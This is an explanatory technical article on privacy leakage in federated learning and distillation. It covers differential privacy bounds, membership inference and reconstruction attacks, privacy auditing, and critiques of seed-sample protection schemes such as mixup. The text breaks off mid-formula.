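# Privacy leakage in collaborative training: seed samples, model outputs, parameters and differential privacy

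## What devices share when they train a model together

Collaborative training is a family of methods by which several data holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks, build one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each holder, or client, trains a model on its own dataset and exchanges something computed from that training with the others, usually through a central server. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for training this way. Competitors tend to hold their data separately, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restrict data collection.

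The model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called parameters. A classifier takes an example, such as an image, and returns a score for each possible class. These scores are called logits. A final step converts them into probabilities, which many authors also call logits. Training compares the output with the correct label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The gradient gives the direction and size of that adjustment.

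In the standard account, each client keeps its raw data and shares something that depends on that data, since it would otherwise be useless for training. Privacy therefore depends on how much an attacker can learn from what is shared. A proposed protection may limit this, or it may only make the shared material look different from the original.

### One training round in three designs

Federated learning is the oldest of the three designs and the simplest to describe. In each round, every client starts with the same parameters, runs a fixed number of training steps on its own examples, and uploads all its updated parameters. The server averages the clients' parameters, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and sends the average back. The clients replace their parameters with this average and start the next round, repeating the process until the average barely changes. In some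 versions, clients send gradients after every step instead, so they transmit more often.

In federated distillation, devices share model outputs instead of parameters. The method builds on knowledge distillation, an older technique in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". *Federated Knowledge Distillation* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture of a dog. The label is only [cat, dog] = [0, 1], while a teacher might output [0.3, 0.7], which also shows how cat-like the dog is. The student trains on the usual error plus a penalty that grows with the gap between its output and the teacher's. Co-distillation doesn't need a teacher trained in advance, because each client uses the average output of all the other clients as its teacher.

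Co-distillation requires teacher and student to score the same example, so clients would have to share their examples or at least send one output for each. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning*, avoided this by grouping examples by label. During local training, each client keeps its model's average output on the examples with each label. For handwritten digits, this means ten averages of ten numbers each. The client uploads these averages, and the server sends each client the corresponding averages over all the other clients. When a client next trains on an image of a 7, the penalty pulls its output towards the other clients' average output for a 7.

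Averaging outputs by label gives every 7 the same target however it is written, and a client with hardly any 7s rarely uses that target. A second version of federated distillation therefore has all clients run their models on a shared public dataset and upload one output per example. Seo and colleagues report that this version can be more accurate than federated learning even when the clients' data differ a good deal. It also changes how private data can leak, because outputs on public examples depend on private ones only through what the model has learned, while per-label averages come directly from the model's outputs on private examples.

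In the hybrid design, devices send model outputs to the server and receive model parameters back. *Distilling On-Device Intelligence at the Network Edge* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for wireless networks, where a phone transmits with far less power than a base station. In the simulations in *Mix2FLD* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2020), the phone transmits at 23 dBm and the base station at 40 dBm, which is about fifty times the power. Outputs are small enough for the weak uplink, and the strong downlink can carry a whole model. Because the server receives only average outputs, it has to train the model it sends back. It does this by knowledge distillation, with the averages as teacher, and needs examples to feed into the student.

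Seed samples are images that each device uploads to the server from its own data. In the experiment of Park and colleagues, each of ten devices uploaded ten of its 500 images (2%). The devices upload the samples once, in the first round, and the server reuses them afterwards. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them "may violate local data privacy", and in later schemes the devices blend, alter or synthesise the images before uploading them.

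| Design | Client uploads | Server returns |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | All parameters (or gradients) | Averaged parameters |
| Federated distillation, by label | One average output per label | Average outputs of the other clients |
| Federated distillation, public dataset | One output per public example | Combined outputs |
| Hybrid | One average output per label, plus seed samples in the first round | Parameters of a model trained at the server |

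### Payload size and privacy

Devices exchange far less data when they share outputs instead of parameters. Jeong and colleagues trained a small image classifier with 1,199,648 parameters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Federated learning moved all of these parameters in each direction at every exchange, while federated distillation moved 100 output values. Over 16 rounds, at 32 bits per value, one device sent and received a total of about 1.23 billion bits with federated learning and 102,400 bits with federated distillation, roughly 12,000 times fewer.

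With ten devices holding uneven mixes of digits, federated distillation reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for federated learning. Jeong and colleagues raised federated distillation's accuracy to as much as 86.4% by giving every device an image generator to fill the gaps in its data. The server trained this generator on seed samples from the devices, so devices that had avoided sharing parameters now had to share images. Total communication, including the generator's download, was still about 26 times smaller than for federated learning.

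The main motive for this work was to reduce communication. Seo and colleagues begin with the example of MobileBERT, a language model designed for phones, whose 25 million parameters would require a 96-megabyte transfer in every round. The proposals discuss privacy mostly to note that raw data stays on the device, or that seed samples create a privacy problem. Jeong and colleagues left formal privacy guarantees to future work, suggesting that clients might add noise to the seed samples they upload.

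Uploading outputs instead of parameters makes the payload about 12,000 times smaller, which gives some privacy protection, though not necessarily in proportion. An uncompressed MNIST image takes up 6,272 bits, so a device's 2,000 training images take up about 12.5 million bits. A single upload of parameters in this experiment is 38 million bits, three times the size of the entire private dataset. A single upload of 100 outputs is 3,200 bits, about half the size of one image, which is too small to reconstruct all 2,000 images pixel by pixel.

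Payload size limits how much can leak, but many damaging facts take very little data to reveal. Whether a particular patient's scan was in a hospital's training set is a single bit. Averaging doesn't make a small payload safe either. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, then hires one more person and announces an average of $505,000. Anyone can work out that the new employee earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. The per-label outputs of federated distillation are also averages, and clients publish new ones every round.

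### Who may be looking, and for what

The server is the obvious observer, since it receives each client's upload separately before averaging. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol exactly and studies what arrives, which leaves participants nothing to detect. A malicious server alters the messages it sends, for example by returning parameters chosen to make the client's next upload reveal more. Shao and colleagues call these passive and active attacks, and note that participants can sometimes detect active attacks by monitoring the messages.

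Other clients can also play either role. They normally receive only combined results, which hide each device's contribution somewhat in a large group but very little in a small one. In the scheme of Jeong and colleagues, each device receives the average of the other devices' outputs, so if only two take part, each receives the other's outputs. Outsiders who obtain the finished model may also probe it for training data, because trained models can retain pieces of that data. Fioretto and colleagues cite a South Korean chatbot that reproduced private conversations from the messages its developer had trained it on.

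These observers have different aims. The most modest is membership inference, deciding whether a given example was in a client's training data. If the dataset consists of people with one disease, membership alone discloses that a person has it. Another aim is to learn the proportions of labels in a client's data. Jeong and colleagues worried about this because the kinds of medical record a device holds or lacks could point to a diagnosis. They observed that a device could infer which labels others were short of from the digits the shared generator could draw. A more ambitious attacker attempts reconstruction, which means recovering a private example or a close likeness of it.

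An attacker's remaining aim is to make a working copy of a client's model, which has little to do with any individual's data. Attackers hardly need to do this in federated learning, because clients share their parameters anyway. In federated distillation, clients keep their parameters private, which Shao and colleagues count as an advantage. But an attacker with enough of a client's outputs can still copy its model through knowledge distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

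### Differential privacy

New attacks keep appearing, so a defence that has survived the known ones may still fail. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the release itself, and it holds whatever method the attacker uses. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the approach. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since deployed it, but according to NIST, the US standards agency, a lack of standards still makes vendors' promises hard to compare. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the agency's guidance on judging them.

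*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the kind of attack that differential privacy has to withstand. Suppose Mr. X is in a medical database, and someone asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both questions concern a large group, but if the exact answers are 130 and 129, they reveal that Mr. X has the trait.

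The remedy is to make the answer random, in such a way that his presence barely affects the odds of any result. Let M be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into whatever is shared. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by the addition or removal of one unit of data, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

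A small ε means that the two datasets produce nearly the same distribution of results, and at ε = 0 with δ = 0 the result cannot depend on the data. δ is a small allowance for failure, which practitioners set well below one divided by the number of records. The inequality holds for any attacker, even one who has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the dataset.

How much randomness this takes depends on the sensitivity of the shared quantity, written Δ, which is the most that one unit of data can change it. Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most 1. It changes the average age of n people aged between 0 and 100 by at most about 100/n, so averages over larger groups need less noise. When the shared quantity is a list of numbers, such as model outputs or parameters, Δ is the greatest straight-line distance that one unit of data can move the whole list.

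The Gaussian mechanism adds to each number independent noise from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The textbook setting is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

which is valid only for ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, proved that the formula cannot simply be extended to large ε, and that it adds more noise than necessary when ε is small. They derived the exact condition, which holds for any ε:

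Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. A computer finds the smallest σ that satisfies it.

For the sickle cell count, suppose Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The textbook formula gives σ ≈ 9.7 and the exact condition gives σ ≈ 7.0. With σ = 7.0, the hospital adds noise to the true count of 130 and publishes, for example, 136. The published figure is within 14 of the truth about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for planning a clinic. An attacker who knows the status of everyone except Mr. X must judge whether the true count was 129 or 130, and the two are almost equally plausible. Leaving δ aside, the result can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so a suspicion of 50% can rise to at most 62%. A system with ε = 8 also satisfies the definition but can offer very little protection,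 since the same calculation permits a rise from 50% to 99.97%.

Each additional release weakens the differential privacy guarantee. Under the basic composition rule, the values of ε add, so sixteen releases at ε = 0.5, one for each round of the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, give a total of ε = 8. Tighter accounting methods give a lower total, but it still grows with the number of rounds.

The definition of differential privacy leaves open what counts as "one unit of data". If the unit is one record, the guarantee hides whether any single image was in a client's dataset, but not facts about the whole dataset, such as its label proportions. If the unit is everything one client holds, the guarantee covers those facts too, but the sensitivity is usually much larger, which requires much more noise. A strong guarantee for each record does not imply a strong one for the client. Fioretto and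 colleagues show that, with δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for a group of k records, so 0.5 per image becomes 1,000 for a device with 2,000 images, which is no meaningful protection.

It also matters who adds the noise. A trusted server can collect exact values and add noise once, to the combined result. If the server is the suspected observer, each client has to add noise before uploading. The noise from all the clients accumulates in the average, so the model is generally less accurate at the same nominal ε.

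Finally, computation on a differentially private result, known as post-processing, cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The hospital may round its noisy count or replace a negative one with zero. A server may average noisy uploads and train a model on them, and an attacker may run any reconstruction method on them, and the original ε and δ still hold. In the hybrid design, if clients add enough noise to their seed samples, the guarantee also covers everything the server computes from those samples alone. But clients compute the average outputs they upload in every round from the private data, so these outputs need their own noise, and their ε counts towards the total.

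## How leakage is measured

Researchers measure leakage by computing the distance between the shared data and the private data, by running an attack and counting its successes, or by proving an upper bound on what any attack can achieve. These measures can give completely different results for the same system.

The distance between the original data and the shared data is the easiest measure of leakage to compute and the least informative. Suppose a client scans a signature in pure black and white and shares the photographic negative, so that each pixel value x becomes 1 − x. Every pixel changes as much as possible, yet anyone can recover the original by inverting the image. The "sample privacy" reported for some altered seed samples is a distance of this kind. *Theoretical Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2024) instead defines leakage by the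 distance between the original data and the attacker's reconstruction. This measure would detect the leak in the negative, since an attacker would invert it, but the result depends on which attack is used.

A successful attack proves that at least as much information leaks as the attack recovered, but a failed attack proves much less because a better one may exist. An upper bound on leakage applies to every attack, though it is sometimes too high to rule any out.

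### Membership inference as a test between two hypotheses

In membership inference, the attacker decides whether the training data included a given example. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a game. A referee trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training example or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to say which it is. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker flags as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Most attacks compute a score for each example and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates.

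The simplest attack flags examples as members when the model makes little error on them, because training reduces the error on training examples. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It was right about 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members, but it could not confidently identify any members. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest error, where the attack was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. It could identify some non-members, since the 1% of photographs with the highest error were all non-members.

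The likelihood-ratio attack corrects for the fact that some examples are simply easy. A model may classify a plain picture of a ship confidently without ever having trained on it. For a target example with a known label, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the training data and trains many "shadow" models on random samples of it, half of them with the target example and half without. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for CIFAR-10.
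2. For each shadow model, the attacker records the probability p that it assigns to the target's correct label, and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)). This stretches out the values near 0 and 1, so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from the models that trained on the target and another to the values from those that did not.
4. The attacker computes the same value for the model under attack and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker flags the target as a member.

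Suppose the value for the model under attack is 4.5 and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the "in" curve is centred on 5 and the "out" curve on 2, the ratio is e³, or about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. If the curves for an easy picture are centred on 5.5 and 5, the same value gives a ratio of about 0.7, which is slight evidence against membership. A single threshold on the error would treat the two pictures alike.

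The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that thresholding the true likelihood ratio gives the highest possible TPR at any fixed FPR. The attack only approximates that ratio, because it reduces a whole model to one number and estimates the curves from samples. It also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train new models for each new batch of targets. In a version that takes less computation, the attacker trains only models without the target and checks whether the attacked model's confidence is unusually high by comparison. At an FPR of 0.1%, this version's TPR was at most 20% lower than the full attack's, in relative terms.

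On CIFAR-10, the full attack found 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the simple error threshold found none. Their average accuracies, 63.8% and 59.4%, barely reflect this difference. An older attack that targets only unusual examples was less accurate than both, at 53.5%, but still found 2.2% of members.

Low false-positive rates matter because members are usually rare among the people an attacker might test. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. With a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker flags 84 members and 999 non-members, so about 8% of the people flagged are members. Carlini and colleagues also reported a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%. At that setting, the attacker flags 22 members and about ten non-members, so about two-thirds of the people flagged are members. The attack exposes those 22 people even if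 its average accuracy is low.

Stronger attacks have continued to appear. In *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) copied the model under attack by knowledge distillation and tracked the error on the target record at successive stages of the copying. On CINIC-10, a larger set of similar photographs, they identified 5.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, at least six times as many as the other attacks they tried. Using only those other attacks would have led to a much lower estimate of leakage from the same models.

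These experiments attack a finished model. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that attackers in this setting can also observe gradients and many successive versions of the model. Even if a test finds little leakage from the final model, the server could have learned more during training.

### Scoring reconstructions, label estimates and copied models

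For images, the basic reconstruction score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE),

so an MSE of 0.01 is 20 dB, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows across the two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between its internal responses, which usually agrees better with human judgements of similarity.

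All these scores average over the whole image, regardless of which part is private. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a car, where recovering the licence plate breaches privacy even if the background is wrong. If the plate covers 1% of the image, an attack that recovers everything except the plate has an MSE of at most 0.01, while one that recovers only the plate may score very badly. Pixel scores also penalise harmless shifts. Moving a pattern of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel gives the worst possible MSE against the original.

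A good score also has to be compared with a baseline, because two handwritten 7s look alike even if the attacker has learnt nothing about the private one. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) compares each MSE with the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbour in the dataset. A reconstruction closer than that is nearly perfect. This comparison is needed even when a reconstruction looks realistic, because the method Balle and colleagues used still drew convincing but wrong digits when they attacked models with strong differential privacy.

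For label proportions, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true proportions p and the attacker's estimate q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the attacker's estimate is exact. If 80% of a clinic's scans are healthy and 20% show a tumour, an estimate of 50/50 gives a divergence of 0.19 and an estimate of 75/25 gives 0.007. Rare classes have little effect on the result, even though they may be the most sensitive. For example, if 1% of a client's records concern a rare disease and the attacker estimates 0.1%, the divergence is only 0.014, although the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. The divergence becomes infinite if the attacker assigns zero to a class that the client does hold.

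Researchers usually judge a copied model by its accuracy on test examples, or by how often it agrees with the original. The baseline matters here too. If the original is 90% accurate and the copy 88%, but the attacker could have reached 85% with public data alone, access to the original added three points. An attacker with a good copy can then run other attacks on it.

### The ceiling on membership inference

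A ceiling on membership inference follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Let D be a dataset that contains the target example and D′ the same dataset without it. Let S be the set of all results that lead the attacker to answer "member". If the target was in the data, the attacker flags it with probability Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the TPR. If it wasn't, the probability is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], which is the FPR. Substituting these into the definition gives

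TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

At an FPR of 0.1%, and with δ small enough to ignore, the TPR is at most about 0.27% for ε = 1 and 5.5% for ε = 4. For ε = 8 the right-hand side is 298%, so the inequality imposes no constraint. The definition also gives a second limit, from the results that lead the attacker to answer "non-member", but here it is 99.97%. At an FPR of 0.001%, the first inequality limits the TPR to about 3% for ε = 8, so even a weak guarantee can limit an attacker who needs to be almost certain.

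These figures hold for any mechanism with the given ε and δ. A particular mechanism may leak less. Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, use the exact ceiling for Gaussian noise. Without the target, the shared quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With the target, the curve shifts by at most the sensitivity Δ. The attacker's best strategy is to flag results beyond some threshold, and choosing the threshold to give the desired FPR leads to

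TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + Δ/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, the exact condition of Balle and Wang requires σ ≈ 0.60Δ. The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is then at most 7.7%, where the general inequality gave no limit.

Kaissis and colleagues' formula also covers N releases with the same noise if Δ/σ is replaced by √N · Δ/σ. Under the basic rule, sixteen releases at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 16, which gives no useful limit on the TPR at this FPR. If each release uses Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001, the formula limits the TPR to 2.2%.

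### The ceiling on reconstruction

Balle and colleagues proved a similar limit for reconstruction. Their attacker knows every training record except one and has some prior idea of what the missing record might be. Let κ be the probability that the attacker's best guess would count as a success before seeing anything shared. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, the probability of success afterwards is at most

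e^ε · κ.

If the missing record had never been in the data, the shared result would be independent of it, and the attacker could succeed with probability at most κ. Including the record can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a successful reconstruction, by at most e^ε, which gives the limit e^ε · κ. Kaissis and colleagues extended this limit to e^ε · κ + δ and showed that, for Gaussian noise, κ replaces the FPR in the exact formula above.

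At ε = 8 with δ = 0, a guess can become at most 2,981 times as likely to succeed, so a one-in-a-million chance rises to at most about 0.3%. The same ε imposes no useful limit on membership inference at an FPR of 0.1%, because 2,981 times 0.1% is more than 100%. The table uses δ = 0.00001, and its Gaussian columns assume a single release.

| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, any mechanism | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, Gaussian noise | One-in-a-million reconstruction, any mechanism | One-in-a-million reconstruction, Gaussian noise |
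|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 7.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

κ is the weak point of any such figure because it depends on what the attacker already knows. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) cautions that a reconstruction limit on its own may reveal little about privacy. Hayes and colleagues suggest setting κ by listing the possibilities. If a licence plate has four unknown digits, there are 10,000 candidates, so κ is 1 in 10,000. At ε = 8, the general limit is then 30% and the Gaussian limit 2%. If the attacker has already narrowed the plate down to ten candidates, the general limit no longer rules anything out and the Gaussian limit is about 65%. An attacker may be able to guess the one private fact in a photograph even if its pixels are almost impossible to guess.

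Hayes and colleagues also showed that a failed attack can be a very misleading measure of leakage. Balle and colleagues had trained a neural network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's parameters, and it failed against every reasonable setting of differential privacy. Hayes and colleagues tested DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum at every step. They gave their attacker the noisy gradients from every training step and a list of ten candidate images, and the attack came close to the proved upper limit on its success.

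The same experiments showed that ε alone doesn't determine the risk of reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues varied the fraction of the data used in each step and adjusted the noise to keep ε at 4 over 100 steps. A blind guess among the ten candidates would succeed 10% of the time. When each step used about 1% of the data, the ceiling on an attack's success rate was roughly 20%, and their attack succeeded 15% of the time. When each step used 99%, the ceiling was 35% and the attack succeeded 32% of the time.

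### Auditing a claimed ε

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm, and the program that runs it may contain a coding error or a wrong setting. Auditors check for this by turning the membership ceiling around:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Auditors plant a known example, called a canary, in some training runs and leave it out of others, then measure how well an attack can tell the runs apart. If the attack flags the canary in 30% of the runs that contain it and 1% of those that do not, ε must be at least about ln(0.30/0.01) ≈ 3.4, so a developer's promise of ε = 2 would be false. Because both rates are estimates, careful auditors use a conservative value for each, which lowers the bound on ε.

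An audit gives only a lower limit on ε, and a poor audit can put that limit far too low. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 8. Its method plants many canaries in a single training run, sums each one's trace over all steps, and compares the bell curve for canaries that were present with the one for canaries that were absent. It gave a lower limit of about 6.7, while two earlier single-run methods gave 4.7 and 3.3. At low ε, such audits may detect nothing. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), every type of canary gave a limit close to zero for models trained at ε = 1. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a low measured leak as "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for calling a model private.

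An audit can also measure leakage above the stated ε when the code has no fault. The usual guarantee compares datasets with and without a record. An attacker may already know that a person took part and want to know which of two possible records is theirs. Exchanging one record for the other means removing one and adding one, so with δ = 0 the guarantee against this attacker can be as weak as 2ε. *Beyond Membership* (2025) found this effect in models trained from scratch on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, where the measured leakage exceeded the ε calculated for adding or removing a record.

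In federated learning, auditors can measure leakage by adding entire clients to the training run. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) adds canary clients that upload random updates, then measures how closely the final model's parameters align with each update. Random directions in a space of millions of parameters are almost at right angles to each other and to the genuine updates, so one training run can include many canaries. In a test on a single Gaussian release with ten million values and a true ε of 10, the method estimated ε as 10.0 ± 0.1.

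*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audits a federated system in which clients help produce synthetic text without training a model. The server sends every client the same 8,192 candidate texts, each client votes for those closest to its own records, and the server sees the vote totals with Gaussian noise added. The differential privacy guarantee covers all of one user's records, with a theoretical ε of 1.695. The auditors replaced 64 candidates with texts designed to attract one user's votes, then simulated a million trials with that user taking part and a million without.

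With the original candidates, the audit gave a lower limit on ε of about 0.27 for users with Yelp reviews and 0.25 for users with tweets. Carefully chosen paraphrases of a real user's texts raised these to 0.56 and 0.68. When the planted user's records were random strings of characters, the limit reached about 1.1 on both datasets. An audit that used only ordinary text would have missed much of the leakage possible for a sufficiently unusual user.

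## Seed samples: private images sent to the server

Seed samples are the most direct leak in collaborative training, because each one starts as a private image. Between 2018 and 2020, overlapping teams, mostly at Yonsei University in Seoul and the University of Oulu in Finland, proposed several ways to protect them. In the first schemes, devices added decoys to hide which classes they were short of. Later schemes deleted pixels, and the last ones blended images in pairs or combined them bit by bit. Each scheme came with a privacy score, but none of the scores measures how much of an image the server can recover.

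### Federated augmentation

Jeong and colleagues called their scheme for sharing an image generator federated augmentation. It works as follows:

1. Each device finds the labels it is short of, its target labels, and uploads a few images of each.
2. To disguise its targets, the device can also upload images with other labels as decoys.
3. The server adds similar images, for example from Google's image search, and trains a generator, a network that draws new images of any class on request.
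4. Every device downloads the generator and draws enough images to even out its own dataset.

In one test, a device with few 2s in its training data recognised only 3.6% of 2s when it trained alone. The generator raised this by 73 percentage points when combined with federated distillation and by 92 points when combined with federated learning.

Jeong and colleagues define two leakage ratios. If a device has T target labels and R decoy labels, its leakage to the server is

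T / (T + R).

If the server cannot tell decoys from targets, this is the chance that a label picked at random from the upload is a target. Leakage to the other devices, which see only what the generator can produce, is T / U, where U is the number of different labels uploaded across all devices.

Both ratios count labels, so they measure how well a device hides which labels it is short of. They ignore the images, which the server receives in full. The main accuracy and communication test used three target labels and no decoys, so the leakage to the server was 3/3 = 1, the highest possible value. The device uploaded 15 images. Devices in this experiment held only five images of each target label, so the device apparently sent every image it had of those three digits. The reported communication total includes 94,080 bits for the upload, exactly the size of 15 complete, uncompressed images.

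Adding decoy labels lowers the leakage ratio but exposes more private images. With three decoy labels of five images each, the leakage would halve to 0.5, and the device would upload 30 private images instead of 15.

The ratio for other devices can also understate label leakage. Suppose two devices each lack three digits, with no overlap and no decoys. The generator can produce six digits, so the ratio is 3/6 = 0.5. But each device knows which three it uploaded, so it can work out that the other device uploaded the remaining three.

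### Relaying images and deleting pixels

*Multi-hop Federated Private Data Augmentation with Sample Compression* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the scheme in which devices pass images along a chain towards the server, each adding its own. In the paper's example, one device lacks 7s and sends some 7s along with 9s as decoys. The next device lacks 9s and needs no decoys of its own, because the 9s are already there. The server receives a mixed batch and cannot tell which device was short of which digit.

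Their label privacy score is one minus the earlier ratio, except that the denominator counts all the labels contributed by devices along the route. A device with one target label scores 0.5 if it adds one decoy label and sends the batch directly to the server. If the batch covers four labels by the time it reaches the server, the score rises to 0.75.

A longer chain raises this score but exposes the images to more recipients. On a five-hop route, four other devices and the server receive the first device's images. The first relay can also identify their source, because no other device has added anything yet. Relaying therefore protects a device's label information from the server, provided the relays do not pass on the information they have, but increases the exposure of the images.

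To protect the images, each device sets a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the pixels in each image to zero before uploading it. At ρ = 0.02, the value used in the accuracy tests, this removes about 16 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit. Many of these are already black, so deleting them changes nothing, and an attacker can usually guess a missing pixel in a stroke from its neighbours. Deleting many more pixels stops the generator from working properly. It still worked at ρ = 0.04, but at ρ = 0.15, with 85% of each image intact, it failed to draw several of the digits.

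Jeong and colleagues describe their sample privacy score as "inspired from local DP", in which each client applies differential privacy to its own data. Randomly deleting pixels does not satisfy local DP for any finite ε. If two images of digits differ in 100 pixels and only 16 pixels are deleted, the two can never produce the same output, so the server can rule out one of them with certainty from a single altered image.

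The score measures how similar the altered images are to one another. It is highest when even the two most different images are close together, so a set of unaltered passport photographs with the same pose and background would also score well.

### Blending images in pairs

Mixup began as a way to improve accuracy by training a model on blends of its examples. Oh and colleagues used it in 2020 to disguise seed samples in the hybrid design, in which clients upload model outputs and download parameters. Each device picks two of its images with different labels, a and b, and uploads

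u = λa + (1 − λ)b,

where λ is a fixed proportion below 0.5, the same for every device. The label is a blend too. If a is a 3 and b is an 8, and λ = 0.1, the upload has the label "10% three, 90% eight".

Models trained at the server on these blends did badly, with lower accuracy than plain federated distillation. Oh and colleagues attributed this to the noise that blending adds, and corrected it with a second step called inverse mixup. The server takes u from one device and finds a blend from another device with the opposite proportions. Suppose the second device has blended an 8, c, and a 3, d, into v = λc + (1 − λ)d. The server combines the two uploads as wu + (1 − w)v and chooses w so that the label comes out as a pure 3. The proportions of 3 have to add up to 1:

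wλ + (1 − w)(1 − λ) = 1, so w = −λ / (1 − 2λ).

At λ = 0.1, w is −0.125, and the server computes

1.125v − 0.125u = 1.0125d + 0.1125c − 0.1125b − 0.0125a.

The weights on the two 3s, d and a, add up to 1, and the weights on the two 8s cancel. Swapping the weights on u and v gives a pure 8 in the same way.

In simulations with ten devices holding 500 images of digits each, this combination was up to 16.7% more accurate than federated learning and up to 17.3% more accurate than federated distillation when the devices had much weaker transmitters than the server. With equally strong links, federated learning was generally the most accurate, though the combination converged 1.9 times faster. Making more inverse mixtures from the same uploads raised accuracy by up to another 1.7%.

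All of these accuracy plots use λ = 0.1, where blending hides very little. The uploaded image is 0.1a + 0.9b, so b is plainly visible with a faint image of a over it. An attacker can also easily recover a wherever the background of b is black, because the pixel value there is exactly 0.1a and only has to be multiplied by ten. With 8-bit pixels, this leaves about 26 levels of grey, which is plenty for reading a digit.

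Oh and colleagues state that an inversely mixed image does not resemble its raw sample, only an arbitrary sample with the same label. The calculation above contradicts this for λ = 0.1, where the inversely mixed image is 1.0125 times one raw image, d, plus small traces of three others. The traces are fainter than expected from their weights because b and c are both 8s and largely cancel.

At λ = 0.4, w is −2 and the result is

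3v − 2u = 1.8d + 1.2c − 1.2b − 0.8a.

This picture is much noisier because the differences between the two 8s and between the two 3s now have large weights. But an honest-but-curious server already holds the uploads u and v, and it computed the new image from them alone. An attacker could learn anything from the uploads that it could learn from the inverse mixture, so the second step cannot add privacy against the server.

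Inverse mixup doesn't destroy information. The server makes one pure 3 and one pure 8 from each pair of uploads, u and v. Anyone who obtains both images can blend them in the proportions λ and 1 − λ to recover u exactly, or swap the proportions to recover v.

### What the sample privacy score measures

Oh and colleagues support their privacy claim with a score, the logarithm of the distance between the blend and the nearer of its two raw images. For mixup, a line of algebra shows what this will be. The difference between the blend and b is

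u − b = λ(a − b),

and the difference between the blend and a is (1 − λ)(b − a), which is longer because λ is below 0.5. The score is therefore

ln λ + ln‖a − b‖,

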